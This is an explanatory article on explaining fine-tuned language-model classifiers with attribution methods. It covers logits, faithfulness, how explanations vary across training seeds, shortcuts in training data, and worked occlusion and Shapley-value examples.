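# Explaining the decisions of fine-tuned language-model classifiers with attribution methods

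## How a fine-tuned classifier reaches a decision, and what an attribution is

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as toxic or acceptable, or written by a person or by a machine. Many classifiers now in use are fine-tuned language models. A developer takes a model that has learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text and trains it further on examples that people have labelled. The resulting model returns a label and a score, but no reasons for either. Attribution methods are meant to supply part of the reason afterwards. They give each word or phrase in a text a number for its share in one output of the model. Software usually displays these numbers as a heat map by colouring the words.

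### From text to decision

Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) built a software library for explaining language models, which they demonstrate in *Interpreto* on the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!". The demonstration uses a classifier that sorts texts into six emotions (sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise) and labels this sentence "joy". The classifier is a fine-tuned version of BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018).

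A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries for BERT). It mostly keeps common words whole and splits unusual ones into pieces. In the Mindful Modeler blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens, with "Krusty" split into "Kr" and "usty". BERT's tokenizer also puts a special classification token in front of every text.

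The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two original BERT models. The vector is the sum of three parts, which represent the token, its position, and, when the input is a pair of sentences, the sentence it belongs to.

The vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds a weighted mixture of information from the whole text to every token's vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The model computes new attention weights for each text, and researchers disagree about whether those weights by themselves explain the model's decision. After the twelfth layer, the vector for "thrilled" depends on the whole sentence, and so does the classification token's vector, which started out identical for every text.

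For fine-tuning, the developer adds a single layer called a classification head. It takes the classification token's final vector h and computes z = Wh + b, where W is a table of weights with one row per class and b holds one constant per class. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) describes a BERT detector of machine-written Turkish news whose W has two rows of 768 weights. The emotion classifier needs six rows. The entries of z are the classes' raw scores, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In an invented example, if joy has a logit of 5, love and surprise have 2 each, and the other three emotions have 0, joy gets a probability of 148.4 / 166.2, or about 0.89.

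With six classes, the decision is normally the class with the highest probability. With two classes, softmax depends only on the gap between the two logits, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₀)), and whoever runs the system picks a threshold for p, which training does not set. A threshold of 0.5 requires a gap above zero, and one of 0.9 requires a gap above about 2.2. Two organisations with different thresholds can therefore run the same model on the same text and reach opposite decisions, even though a list of the words that raised the score will be the same for both.

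Readers can also easily mistake the probability for a success rate. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited five recent language-model classifiers that return probabilities in a single pass and write no explanation. For one emergency-department note, a model returned 0.896 for "immediate", 0.061 for "urgent" and 0.043 for "non-urgent", with a "confidence" field of 0.632. On four of the five models, this field was one minus the ratio of the probabilities' entropy to the largest entropy possible, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are. The field therefore adds no information about accuracy to the probabilities themselves. Measuring how often a model is right requires checking its decisions against known answers.

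### Where the weights come from

BERT's weights come from two stages of training. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the text on both sides, using 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. Pre-training needs no human labels. In fine-tuning, they attached the new output layer and trained the model on labelled examples, adjusting all 110 million parameters to raise the probability of the correct label. Starting from the pre-trained model, every result in their paper took at most an hour on a single cloud processor. For six emotions, the new layer has only 4,614 parameters, so nearly all of the classifier's parameters start from pre-trained values, which the labelled examples only modify. The new layer starts from random values, and retraining from different ones can change the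 explanations.

BERT is an encoder, so each token can draw on the text before and after it. Newer encoders work the same way. For example, *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) adds a one-layer head for five sentiment classes to ModernBERT-large, an encoder with 395 million parameters, and updates all of the encoder's parameters.

The other common design starts from a generative model of the kind behind chatbots, which reads from left to right. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, tried two ways of making such a model classify patents. One puts a head on the vector of the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole text. The other trains the model to write the label after a prompt. In their main comparisons, neither way was better by a statistically significant margin. On the patents with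 a single label, the best model with a head scored about the same as an encoder specialised in patents (0.860 against 0.854 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). The encoders processed 36 to 93 texts a second, while the generative models processed fewer than five. Speed matters here because some attribution methods run the model hundreds of times to explain one text.

Encoders also classify better for their size. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained encoders and generative models in matched pairs on the same data. On a standard test of inference between sentences, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a generative model with one billion, even after the larger model was trained further to work as an encoder. They also report 90 million downloads of the base BERT model in March 2025, so a classifier that someone has to explain today may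 well use a 2018 design.

A model that generates its label as text has no classification head. It outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 200,000 entries for GPT-5 according to Mindful Modeler, and the log-probability of the label's token serves as the class score. Some commercial providers withhold these probabilities. Anyone explaining the decision then sees only the label, and will miss changes to the text that make the label less probable without changing it.

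### A model with readable weights

Logistic regression on word counts, a much older kind of text classifier, computes z = b + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …, where nⱼ is the number of times word j occurs and wⱼ is the weight that training gave it. If "thrilled" has a weight of 2.1 and occurs once, it adds 2.1 to the log-odds of joy (the logarithm of the probability of joy divided by the probability of its absence). This product of weight and count is the word's entire contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) notes that practitioners routinely inspect these products when they debug a linear model. The model is crude, however, because it counts single words and applies the same weights to every text, so it also adds 2.1 for "thrilled" in "not thrilled".

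The weights in BERT's classification head are just as visible, but they multiply the coordinates of a vector in which twelve layers have mixed information from the whole text, so no coordinate corresponds to a single word. An attribution method has to construct something like the product of weight and count for each word, because BERT doesn't compute one.

### Attribution, defined

An attribution is a function that takes a model f, a text x of n tokens and a chosen output o, and returns n numbers a₁, …, aₙ, where aᵢ is the contribution of token i to that output. Sundararajan and colleagues add a baseline to the definition, which is a neutral input with which the method compares the text. They reason that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause.

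In logistic regression, the attribution of word j is wⱼ(nⱼ − nⱼ′), where wⱼ is the word's weight, nⱼ is its count in the text, and nⱼ′ is its count in the baseline. If the baseline is an empty text, the attribution is wⱼnⱼ. If the baseline is an average text, a word can receive an attribution for being absent from the text.

A token's number is positive if the token raised the chosen output relative to the baseline and negative if it lowered it. In the demonstration by Poché and colleagues, "thrilled" raises the output for "joy" the most. Their library reports one number per word by default, because fragments of words are hard to interpret.

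This definition requires n numbers but does not restrict how they are calculated, so quite different procedures satisfy it.

### Which output to explain

The same sentence has a separate attribution for each of the six emotions. Even for a single emotion, the attribution scores depend on whether the method explains the probability, the logit, or the difference between two logits.

Users see the probability, but it flattens out near 0 and 1. Delaunay describes a triage note with two warning signs, either of which would be enough. Deleting one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a substantial loss of evidence, but lower the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The flattening also affects methods that use gradients (the rate at which an output changes as the input changes). *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) shows that softmax multiplies the gradient of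 the target logit by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.011 when p is 0.989.

Explaining the probability instead of the logit can distort attributions, as an example in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) shows. Suppose the logit is x₁ + x₂, and both inputs are zero in the baseline, where the probability is 0.5. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the probability is practically 1, and x₁ gets credit for the entire rise of 0.5. If both are 100, the probability is still practically 1, but each input gets credit for only 0.25. The attribution of x₁ halves even though its contribution to the logit doubles, so the paper recommends explaining the logit.

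Logits also have a defect: adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, so the level of any one logit is arbitrary. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to attack an image classifier. The altered network adds to every class score an equal term that depends on one corner of the image. Its probabilities stay the same, but heat maps based on logits no longer properly show where the football is. The problem can also arise without tampering. In *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), the raw logits of GPT-2, an early generative model, were around −100. A method that passes the output score back through the network produced inverted heat maps, with attributions that summed to a negative number on 99.5% of the examples. Subtracting the average logit removed the arbitrary offset.

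The difference between two logits is unaffected by a constant added to both, and it doesn't saturate as a softmax probability does. It also fits the question people tend to ask, which is why the model chose this class over some other class, the "foil". *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that an explanation of a classification should answer that question. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) develops the idea for text classifiers, including one that assigns occupations to biographies, and *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) extends it to generative models. If "thrilled" adds 3.0 to the logit for joy and 2.6 to the logit for surprise, it will dominate an explanation of joy even though it adds only 0.4 to joy's lead over surprise.

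For a two-class model, the difference between the logits is the log-odds, and a threshold on the probability is also a threshold on the log-odds. The log-odds are therefore a sensible default quantity to explain for a yes-or-no decision. Poché and colleagues set their library to explain logits because softmax makes each class's probability depend on all the others. With that setting, a user explaining a two-class model needs the attributions for both classes, since neither logit determines the decision alone.

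### One decision and the model in general

An attribution is a local explanation, which means it concerns one text. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the vectors that attribution methods produce this way. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over many texts. In logistic regression, one list of weights serves as both, but for a fine-tuned classifier, knowing that "thrilled" drove one decision does not show what the word does in the next text.

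Poché and colleagues sketch a case in which the local view does not reveal the problem. A practitioner is debugging an emotion classifier that makes mistakes, although the highlighted words look reasonable. An analysis of the concepts that matter for each class across the data suggests that the model does not separate fear from sadness well. The cause is that different data sources had numbered the classes differently. A summary of the whole model, however, would not tell the writer of a rejected text which words contributed to the rejection.

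### Faithfulness and plausibility

Reasonable-looking highlights are weak evidence about what a model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. Researchers had often confused the two.

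Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they rely on the model at the right moments and do better at their task, yet the highlights reflect nothing in the model's computation. Better decisions by users therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. Asking people whether the highlights look right cannot establish it either, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out scoring explanations against words that human annotators marked as important, since that favors methods that show what the model should have used rather than what it did use.

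An unfaithful explanation matters more when the text or record is about a person. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) raises the same concern about legal texts, where such an explanation can make biased or arbitrary patterns look principled.

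Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation approximates a much larger computation and loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, and to ask whether it is faithful enough for its intended use. Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. Nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so they use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions can vary from one task or model to another.

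## Why these models are hard to explain

Fine-tuned classifiers are harder to explain than logistic regression, partly because of how the network combines words and partly because training produces just one of many networks that would have performed equally well.

### A word's effect depends on the words around it

A word's effect on a classifier's score can depend on the other words in the sentence. Suppose a classifier gives a neutral sentence a score of 0 for joy. Adding "thrilled" raises the score to 3.0, adding only "not" lowers it to −0.5, and adding both lowers it to −2.0. So "thrilled" adds 3.0 when "not" is absent and subtracts 1.5 when "not" is present. Both figures are correct, but an attribution for "not thrilled" assigns each word only one number. Averaging the two figures gives "thrilled" 0.75, which is positive even though removing the word from this sentence would raise the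 score. Attribution methods disagree partly because they use different rules to divide such joint effects among words.

The dependence on context comes largely from attention. In each layer, the model multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the key of every token in the text by taking their dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). It divides each dot product by the square root of d, the number of coordinates in a key, and uses softmax to turn the results into weights that add up to one. The token receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The whole calculation is usually written as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The matrices stay the same after training, but the queries and keys change with the text, so the model processes "thrilled" differently when "not" stands next to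 it.

*Explainability and machine learning (for text)* (Loncour, 2025), a master's thesis on how stable explanations are, illustrates attention with an example from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. In "a fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest", attention passes information from "fluffy" and "blue" to "creature", so that the vector for "creature" comes to represent a fluffy blue creature.

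### Information spreads between words

After several layers, it is hard to tell which word a piece of information came from. Suppose a text has two tokens, and in every layer each token's vector keeps 80% of its own content and takes 20% from the other. After three layers, 61% of each vector's content still comes from its own token. After twelve layers, the figure is 50.1%, and the two vectors are almost the same mixture. Real layers mix content in varying shares and also transform it, so the calculation only shows how quickly the origin can become unclear. A large weight on the final vector at "creature" may therefore reflect information from "fluffy". An attribution method has to trace the information back through every layer to the original words.

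Some attributions are hard to interpret. Loncour trained classifiers on ten-word sentences in which only a first name, John or James, determined the class. When he added a full stop to every sentence, the last token received a clearly higher attribution than before, although the full stop could not help to tell the classes apart. He removed the full stops from his other datasets, but every irrelevant word still received a small attribution. He puts this down to attention linking each word with all the others.

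### Evidence that no single word carries

Some evidence that a classifier might use, such as a grammatical relation or a dependency between distant parts of a text, has no single location. Heat maps cannot show such evidence because they colour tokens one at a time, as Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, a study of classifiers that separate French-language news reports from opinion pieces.

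Even with a simple model, a heat map of the words in a text can't show every feature the model uses. One study of news and opinion articles trained a logistic regression alongside its fine-tuned classifiers, using nineteen linguistic features such as adjectives, numbers, quotation marks and first-person pronouns. Two of the features, average word length and vocabulary variety, describe the whole article. The regression has an exact weight for each, but a heat map can't show these weights because they don't belong to particular words. The problem is worse for a fine-tuned classifier, because nobody has a list of the features it uses. It might, for instance, use length, since the opinion articles in the study average 705 tokens and the news articles 360.

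Decisions that depend on missing words are also hard to explain. Loncour gives the example of neutral film reviews, which people recognise by their lack of strong sentiment. News reports may likewise differ from opinion pieces in what they leave out. Logistic regression can assign importance to an absent word, but a heat map colours only the words in the text. If a classifier rejects a job application for not mentioning a required licence, the map will colour other words, and the applicant may conclude that those words caused the rejection.

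### Shortcuts in the training data

Fine-tuning rewards any cue that helps predict the labels of the training texts. If opinion pieces in the training data happen to use the word "Flemish" more often than news reports do, the word becomes evidence of opinion. A cue that predicts a label but isn't part of the label's meaning is called a shortcut.

Bogaert and colleagues found likely shortcuts by looking for words that mattered across many articles. For each of ten classifiers, they averaged the attributions of frequent tokens over 1,000 test articles, then kept the tokens that ranked in the top hundred for at least five classifiers. The news list contained days of the week, quoting verbs such as "specified", and the news agency AFP. The opinion list contained "disaster", "in short" and the exclamation mark. The researchers regard two other entries, "parking" in the news list and "Flemish"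 in the opinion list, as dataset artifacts that remained even though they had chosen news articles on subjects similar to those of the opinion pieces.

AFP is a less clear case, because a news agency credit may be excellent evidence that a publisher filed an article under news but does not make the article factual. Whether the credit counts as a shortcut depends on what the user wants the label to mean, which cannot be determined from an attribution.

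A classifier that relies on shortcuts can also lose accuracy on texts from other sources. The articles came from RTBF, a Belgian public broadcaster. The best accuracy of any fine-tuned classifier was 96.6% on unseen RTBF articles and 90.5% on articles from the newspaper *Le Soir*. The drop is consistent with reliance on cues peculiar to RTBF, though the *Le Soir* articles were also longer.

Even artificial data are hard to keep free of unintended clues to the class. Loncour first considered collecting sentences that contain "positive" for one class and "negative" for the other, but the surrounding words would have differed too, and a model could have used those instead. He therefore put John or James into otherwise identical sentences. When he tried deleting the name from one class, those texts became one word shorter than the rest, so a model could identify the class by length.

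When a classifier relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation of its decision looks wrong to the reader. If an attribution map highlights "parking" in a news article, the reader may blame the attribution method when the classifier is at fault. A map that highlights "disaster" in an opinion piece looks right, so few readers would think to check it.

### Many models fit the same data

Suppose that "brilliant" and "moving" always occur together in a set of training reviews. A linear model can give them weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. Each training review gets the same score in all three cases, but the attributions differ. A logistic regression that penalises large weights will choose 1 and 1 every time. A neural network has many good solutions, and which one training reaches depends partly on chance.

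The random element comes from a seed, an arbitrary number that starts the computer's random number generator. In fine-tuning, the seed determines the starting values of the classification head, the order of the training texts, and the parts of the network that training temporarily switches off to prevent overfitting.

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran two tests of explanations, using four encoders on four datasets. In one test, they trained each classifier twice from different starting values and compared the top quarter of tokens in the two explanations wherever the predictions agreed. They measured overlap as the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either, which would be about 14% for random lists. The average overlap was 56% for integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to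 each token on the way from a baseline to the text. It was 65% for KernelSHAP, which masks many combinations of words, and 67% and 68% for two simpler gradient methods. In a text of twenty tokens, an overlap of 67% means that four of the top five tokens match.

The other test compared a trained classifier with an "untrained" one, which kept the trained one's encoder but had random layers on top. Their explanations should differ considerably, and for KernelSHAP they did, with an average overlap of 29%. For the three gradient methods the overlap was 50%, 64% and 69%, close to the overlap between two trained classifiers. This is less surprising given that most of the network was the same in both. Zafar and colleagues also found that removing the highlighted tokens changed the untrained classifier's prediction sooner than removing random ones. An explanation can therefore pass a removal test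 without reflecting much of what the model learned from the labels.

They suggest that redundancy in text is one cause of the differences. A favourable film review usually contains several words of praise, any of which may be enough for the classifier to label it positive, as with "brilliant" and "moving" above. *More Than Words* (2021) repeated the tests with whole sentences as the units of explanation. With attributions based on Shapley values (a unit's average effect over all orders of adding the units), sentence attributions were more stable than token attributions across starting values in eight of twelve comparisons. Using sentences can remove some of the variation that arises when credit shifts between words in the same sentence, but it also shows less about which words mattered.

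### Two hundred classifiers for the same task

Two trained models per dataset give little idea of how widely explanations can vary. Bogaert and colleagues trained 200 models by fine-tuning CamemBERT, a French encoder with 110 million parameters, on the same 8,000 RTBF articles with different seeds. The models' accuracy on 1,000 unseen articles ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%.

Differences in explanation would be less troubling if they came from differences in quality, because a user could choose the best model. The researchers looked for equivalent models, whose accuracies do not differ significantly. They calculated z = |a − b| / √(p(1 − p)/n), where a and b are the highest and lowest accuracies in a group, p is their average, and n is the number of test articles. They treated a z above 1.96 as significant. For all 200 models, z is about 5.0. For the 100 models with the closest accuracies, which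 run from 95.0% to 95.7%, it is about 1.05, so a user has no reason to prefer any of them based on accuracy. With a larger test set, smaller differences would be significant and the group would shrink, but more training runs could add models to it.

They then picked texts on which the models agreed and explained each decision with relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. To measure how similar the explanations were, they divided the explanations of a text into two groups, joined each group into one list of numbers, and correlated the two lists. They repeated this 10,000 times with different groupings. Identical explanations would give a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones 0.

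For all 200 models, the correlation was about 0.15 on one text and 0.39 on the other. For the 100 models with the closest accuracies, it was 0.13 and 0.38, so weaker models did not cause the low correlations. The researchers also plotted the attributions for each token and found that, as they added more models, every token in the text eventually received a non-zero attribution from at least some of them.

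For example, all the models correctly classified as news an article about a parliamentary motion that calls for negotiation between the parties and coordination with the European Union, but the explanations differed between seeds. With two of the seeds, the explanation highlighted punctuation, quotation marks and conjunctions, which suggests that the models had picked up the style of news writing. With a third seed, it highlighted "parties", "government" and "European Union", which suggests that the subject was decisive. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would not know that another seed had produced a different one.

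However, the correlations come from just two short news articles of about fifty tokens each, and the study used one language, one pre-trained model and one attribution method. The gap between 0.15 and 0.39 is also too large to treat either figure as typical. Bogaert and colleagues claim only that such variation can occur under reasonable conditions, and that anyone explaining this kind of model therefore needs to measure it.

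Their logistic regression doesn't have this problem, because its training converges on a single solution and the same text always gets the same explanation. But it misclassified about 11% of the articles, while the CamemBERT models misclassified between 3.4% and 6.9%. The researchers then added nine features suggested by the CamemBERT explanations, such as quoting verbs and discourse markers. Accuracy on RTBF articles rose only from 88.9% to 89.6%, which was not a significant gain, but accuracy on *Le Soir* rose significantly, from 76.8% to 80.6%. So even unstable explanations contained some usable information about the task. Whether the stable model is worth the extra errors depends on the use. Its heat maps are also incomplete, because two of its features describe the whole text.

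### When explanations agree

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) used tasks where the right explanation is known in advance. Their main dataset has 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes, identical except that one contains "John" where the other contains "James". They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, with 200 seeds and kept 100 models, all of which classified every test sentence correctly. To measure stability, they correlated each model's explanation of a text with the average explanation of the other 99, then averaged the correlations.

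Stability was close to perfect, and only the name received a high attribution. Relevance propagation is therefore not inherently unstable. When the researchers shuffled the words in each sentence and trained new models, stability fell slightly, and the difference was significant for all but one of the texts. The name still determined the class, so word order should not have mattered. The researchers suspect that the models keep weak links between words, that these links should have dropped to zero, and that they show up in the attributions from relevance propagation.

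The next dataset used the absence of a word to distinguish the classes. One class still contained "John", but in the other a random word replaced it. The models again reached perfect accuracy, but explanations for the class without "John" were much less stable, with values around 0.7. The words with the highest average attribution tended to be at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. None of these words can represent the missing name. The models may have relied partly on the random word not fitting its sentence, which is the kind of shortcut Loncour had tried to avoid.

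The value of 0.7 is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.15 and 0.39, because it is a correlation with an average of many explanations, while they are correlations between single explanations. Averaging cancels out noise, which raises the correlation. If each explanation is a common pattern plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.7 with the average corresponds to roughly 0.5 between two single explanations, and the earlier 0.15 and 0.39 correspond to about 0.39 and 0.62 with the average. Explanations for the class without a marker were therefore only somewhat more stable than those for the better of the two news articles.

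Loncour and colleagues also compared two realistic tasks. Accuracy was around 96% on the news and opinion task and 99.8% on the task of telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts. The tasks differed significantly in stability, and this difference was larger than the effect of either word order or class. The researchers think the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, whereas separating news from opinion requires a finer understanding of how words relate. They add that text length and language could also explain part of the gap.

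Text length probably affects the stability of explanations. The news and opinion texts were more than twice as long as the abstracts, and in Loncour's thesis explanations were less stable for fifty-word sentences than for ten-word ones, even though a single name still decided the class. Task difficulty alone does not seem to account for the instability. Loncour compared news and opinion with French film reviews, with all texts cut to fifty words, and concluded that a task's difficulty and the stability of its explanations are separate matters. In the experiment with the missing name, the models made no mistakes but their explanations still varied, so high accuracy does not guarantee stable explanations.

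### Is the model unstable, or the method?

Explanations of two models can differ and both be correct. Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, as Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch argue in a survey that Bogaert and colleagues cite. If one classifier relies on quotation marks and another on the names of institutions, faithful explanations of the two should differ. Sundararajan and colleagues require identical attributions for networks that produce the same output for every possible input, but models trained with different seeds don't meet that condition because they disagree on some texts, even though their overall accuracy is similar.

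This reply is sound as a defence of attribution methods. It does less for the person who receives the explanation. Bogaert and colleagues imagine an automated legal judgment with many quite different explanations that are equally good from the algorithm's point of view. Presenting one of them would be partly arbitrary, however convincing it looked. The explanation may truthfully describe the model that made the decision, but it does not show that the highlighted words would have mattered to another model with equally good results. (For some people, another seed would even change the decision.)

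The experiments suggest that both the model and the method contribute to the variation in explanations. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (2025), Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert compared two versions of CamemBERT on the same news and opinion task, using the same attribution method. They trained all of one version, but only the classification head of the other, whose encoder was frozen. They explained a 51-word text with 100 seeds and kept the seven highest-ranked words each time. Only ten different words appeared in the top seven with the frozen encoder, compared with most of the words in the text after full fine-tuning. Since the method was the same, the difference must come from the models, which fits the idea that training more weights leaves more room for different solutions.

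The choice of attribution method also affects how similar the explanations are across models. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) introduced ALTI, which tracks how the layers mix information from different tokens. Across ten BERT classifiers trained with different seeds, ALTI's explanations were more alike than those of gradient methods. That could mean ALTI picks up less noise. But stability alone is weak evidence of quality, because a method that always highlighted the longest word would be perfectly stable and reveal nothing about the model.

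Results also depend on how stability is measured. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is mainly about formal limits on ranking features, but it includes a small test of five fine-tuned versions of DistilBERT, a compressed form of BERT, on sentences from film reviews. The test used attention weights as attributions and counted how often pairs of tokens changed order. Only 14.5% of the pairs were unstable, which is much less instability than the correlations indicated for the news articles. The two findings don't contradict each other, however, because the texts, model, attributions and measure all differ.

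In *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*, Bogaert and Standaert (2024) proposed measuring signal, which is how much the average attribution varies from word to word, and noise, which is how much a word's attribution varies from seed to seed. Their 2025 paper with Descampe shows that the signal-to-noise ratio can stay the same when words swap places in individual explanations, even though a reader would see quite different maps. The paper therefore recommends using correlation with the average explanation to compare models and tasks, together with a plot of the spread for each word.

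Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. They compared heat maps from early and late in the training of three networks that classify chest X-rays, using images that all three classified correctly at both stages. With one method, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, with an overlap of 0.78 between the two stages, against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With another, DenseNet201's maps were the most stable, at 0.69 against 0.64 for InceptionV3. The third network had the least stable maps with both methods.

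This evidence is indirect for text classifiers, because the experiment used images and compared stages of training, during which the networks actually changed. The studies of text instead compared finished models with different seeds. The recommendation still holds for text, because the results for frozen encoders and for ALTI show separately that the model and the method each affect stability.

Someone who has to explain a text classifier can measure the variation by training more models. In the study by Bogaert and colleagues, one pass through the training data took four minutes on a single graphics card and each model needed two passes, so ten extra models would take about 80 minutes. Words that rank highly in most of the ten are more likely to be useful evidence for the task itself. Words that rank highly only in the model that made the decision may still have driven it, so an explanation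 of that decision should include them.

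## Measuring the effect of removing words and phrases

The most direct way to measure a word's contribution is to remove it, run the classifier again and compare the two scores. Removal methods need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work on commercial models whose weights are secret. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), these methods differ in how they remove part of an input, which output they measure, and how they condense the results into an explanation. With text, the user also has to decide what counts as a part.

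### Units, replacements and queries

Suppose an employer uses a classifier to read job references and wants to know why the phrase "never missed deadlines" in one reference gets a high logit for the class "reliable". The units are the three words, and removing a word means deleting it. The classifier scores every possible combination of kept and deleted words.

| Words left in the text | Logit for "reliable" |
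|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| never | −0.4 |
| missed | −1.0 |
| deadlines | 0.2 |
| never missed | 0.8 |
| never deadlines | −0.2 |
| missed deadlines | −1.6 |
| never missed deadlines | 2.0 |

A real classifier would rarely give an empty text a score of exactly 0, but the zero keeps the sums simple.

The units can be smaller or larger than words. The library by Poché and colleagues lets the user choose tokens, words or sentences, and any group of tokens can serve as a unit if the software removes and restores them together. In an example from Mindful Modeler, the three tokens of the place name "Palm Coast" form one unit. Larger units need fewer queries but give a coarser explanation.

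The table contains everything that deletion can reveal about these three words. Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME summarise it differently.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one unit at a time from the complete text. The attribution of unit i is f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ), where f is the classifier's score and x₋ᵢ is the text without that unit. "Never" gets 2.0 − (−1.6) = 3.6, "missed" gets 2.0 − (−0.2) = 2.2, and "deadlines" gets 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. A text of n units needs n + 1 queries, so this three-word text needs four.

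The method predates the language models it now explains. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) traces it to 2008 work by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and to 2014 work on images by Zeiler and Fergus, under the name "occlusion sensitivity".

Each attribution is the amount the score would fall if that word alone were missing. Without "never", the reference becomes a complaint about missed deadlines, and the score falls from 2.0 to −1.6. The three attributions add up to 7.0, but the whole phrase scores only 2.0, so they can't be read as shares of the score.

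Occlusion can also miss evidence that occurs twice. Suppose a film review scores 2 if it contains "brilliant", "moving" or both. When it contains both, removing either word leaves the score at 2, so each gets an attribution of 0, and a reader might conclude that the praise didn't matter. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found that deleting a single word reduced the accuracy of fine-tuned BERT classifiers only marginally, which is consistent with such redundancy.

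### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. For text, the method starts with no words, adds them one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the classifier's score. Since the change depends on the order in which words are added, a word's Shapley value is its average effect over all orders.

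The three words can be added in six orders. "Missed" comes first in two of them and lowers the score by 1.0 each time. When it comes after "never" and before "deadlines", it raises the score by 1.2, from −0.4 to 0.8. When it comes after "deadlines" and before "never", it lowers the score by 1.8. In the remaining two orders, it comes last and raises the score by 2.2. The average is (−1.0 − 1.0 + 1.2 − 1.8 + 2.2 + 2.2) / 6 = 0.3. The same calculation gives 1.3 for "never" and 0.4 for "deadlines".

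The general formula collects the orders in which the same words come before word i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that does not include word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the score of the text when only the words in S are kept.

The three values add up to 2.0, the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the empty one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls this property local accuracy. It also requires that an absent unit gets no credit. A third property, consistency, requires that a unit's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the unit contributes at least as much in every combination. Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that give each unit one number and add them up, only Shapley values have all three properties.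 Their framework, SHAP, made Shapley values a common choice for explaining classifiers. But the proof assumes that a method of removing words has already been chosen, so two people who remove words differently can get different Shapley values that are both correct.

### Why the two rankings differ

Occlusion ranks "missed" above "deadlines", while Shapley values rank it slightly below. Splitting the score into the effects of single words and the additional effects of combinations shows why. Alone, "never" contributes −0.4, "missed" −1.0 and "deadlines" 0.2. The first two add up to −1.4, but "never missed" scores 0.8, so the pair has a joint effect of 2.2. The same calculation gives "missed deadlines" a joint effect of −0.8 and "never deadlines" none. All these effects add up to 0.2, so the remaining 1.8 of the full score of 2.0 is the joint effect of all three words.

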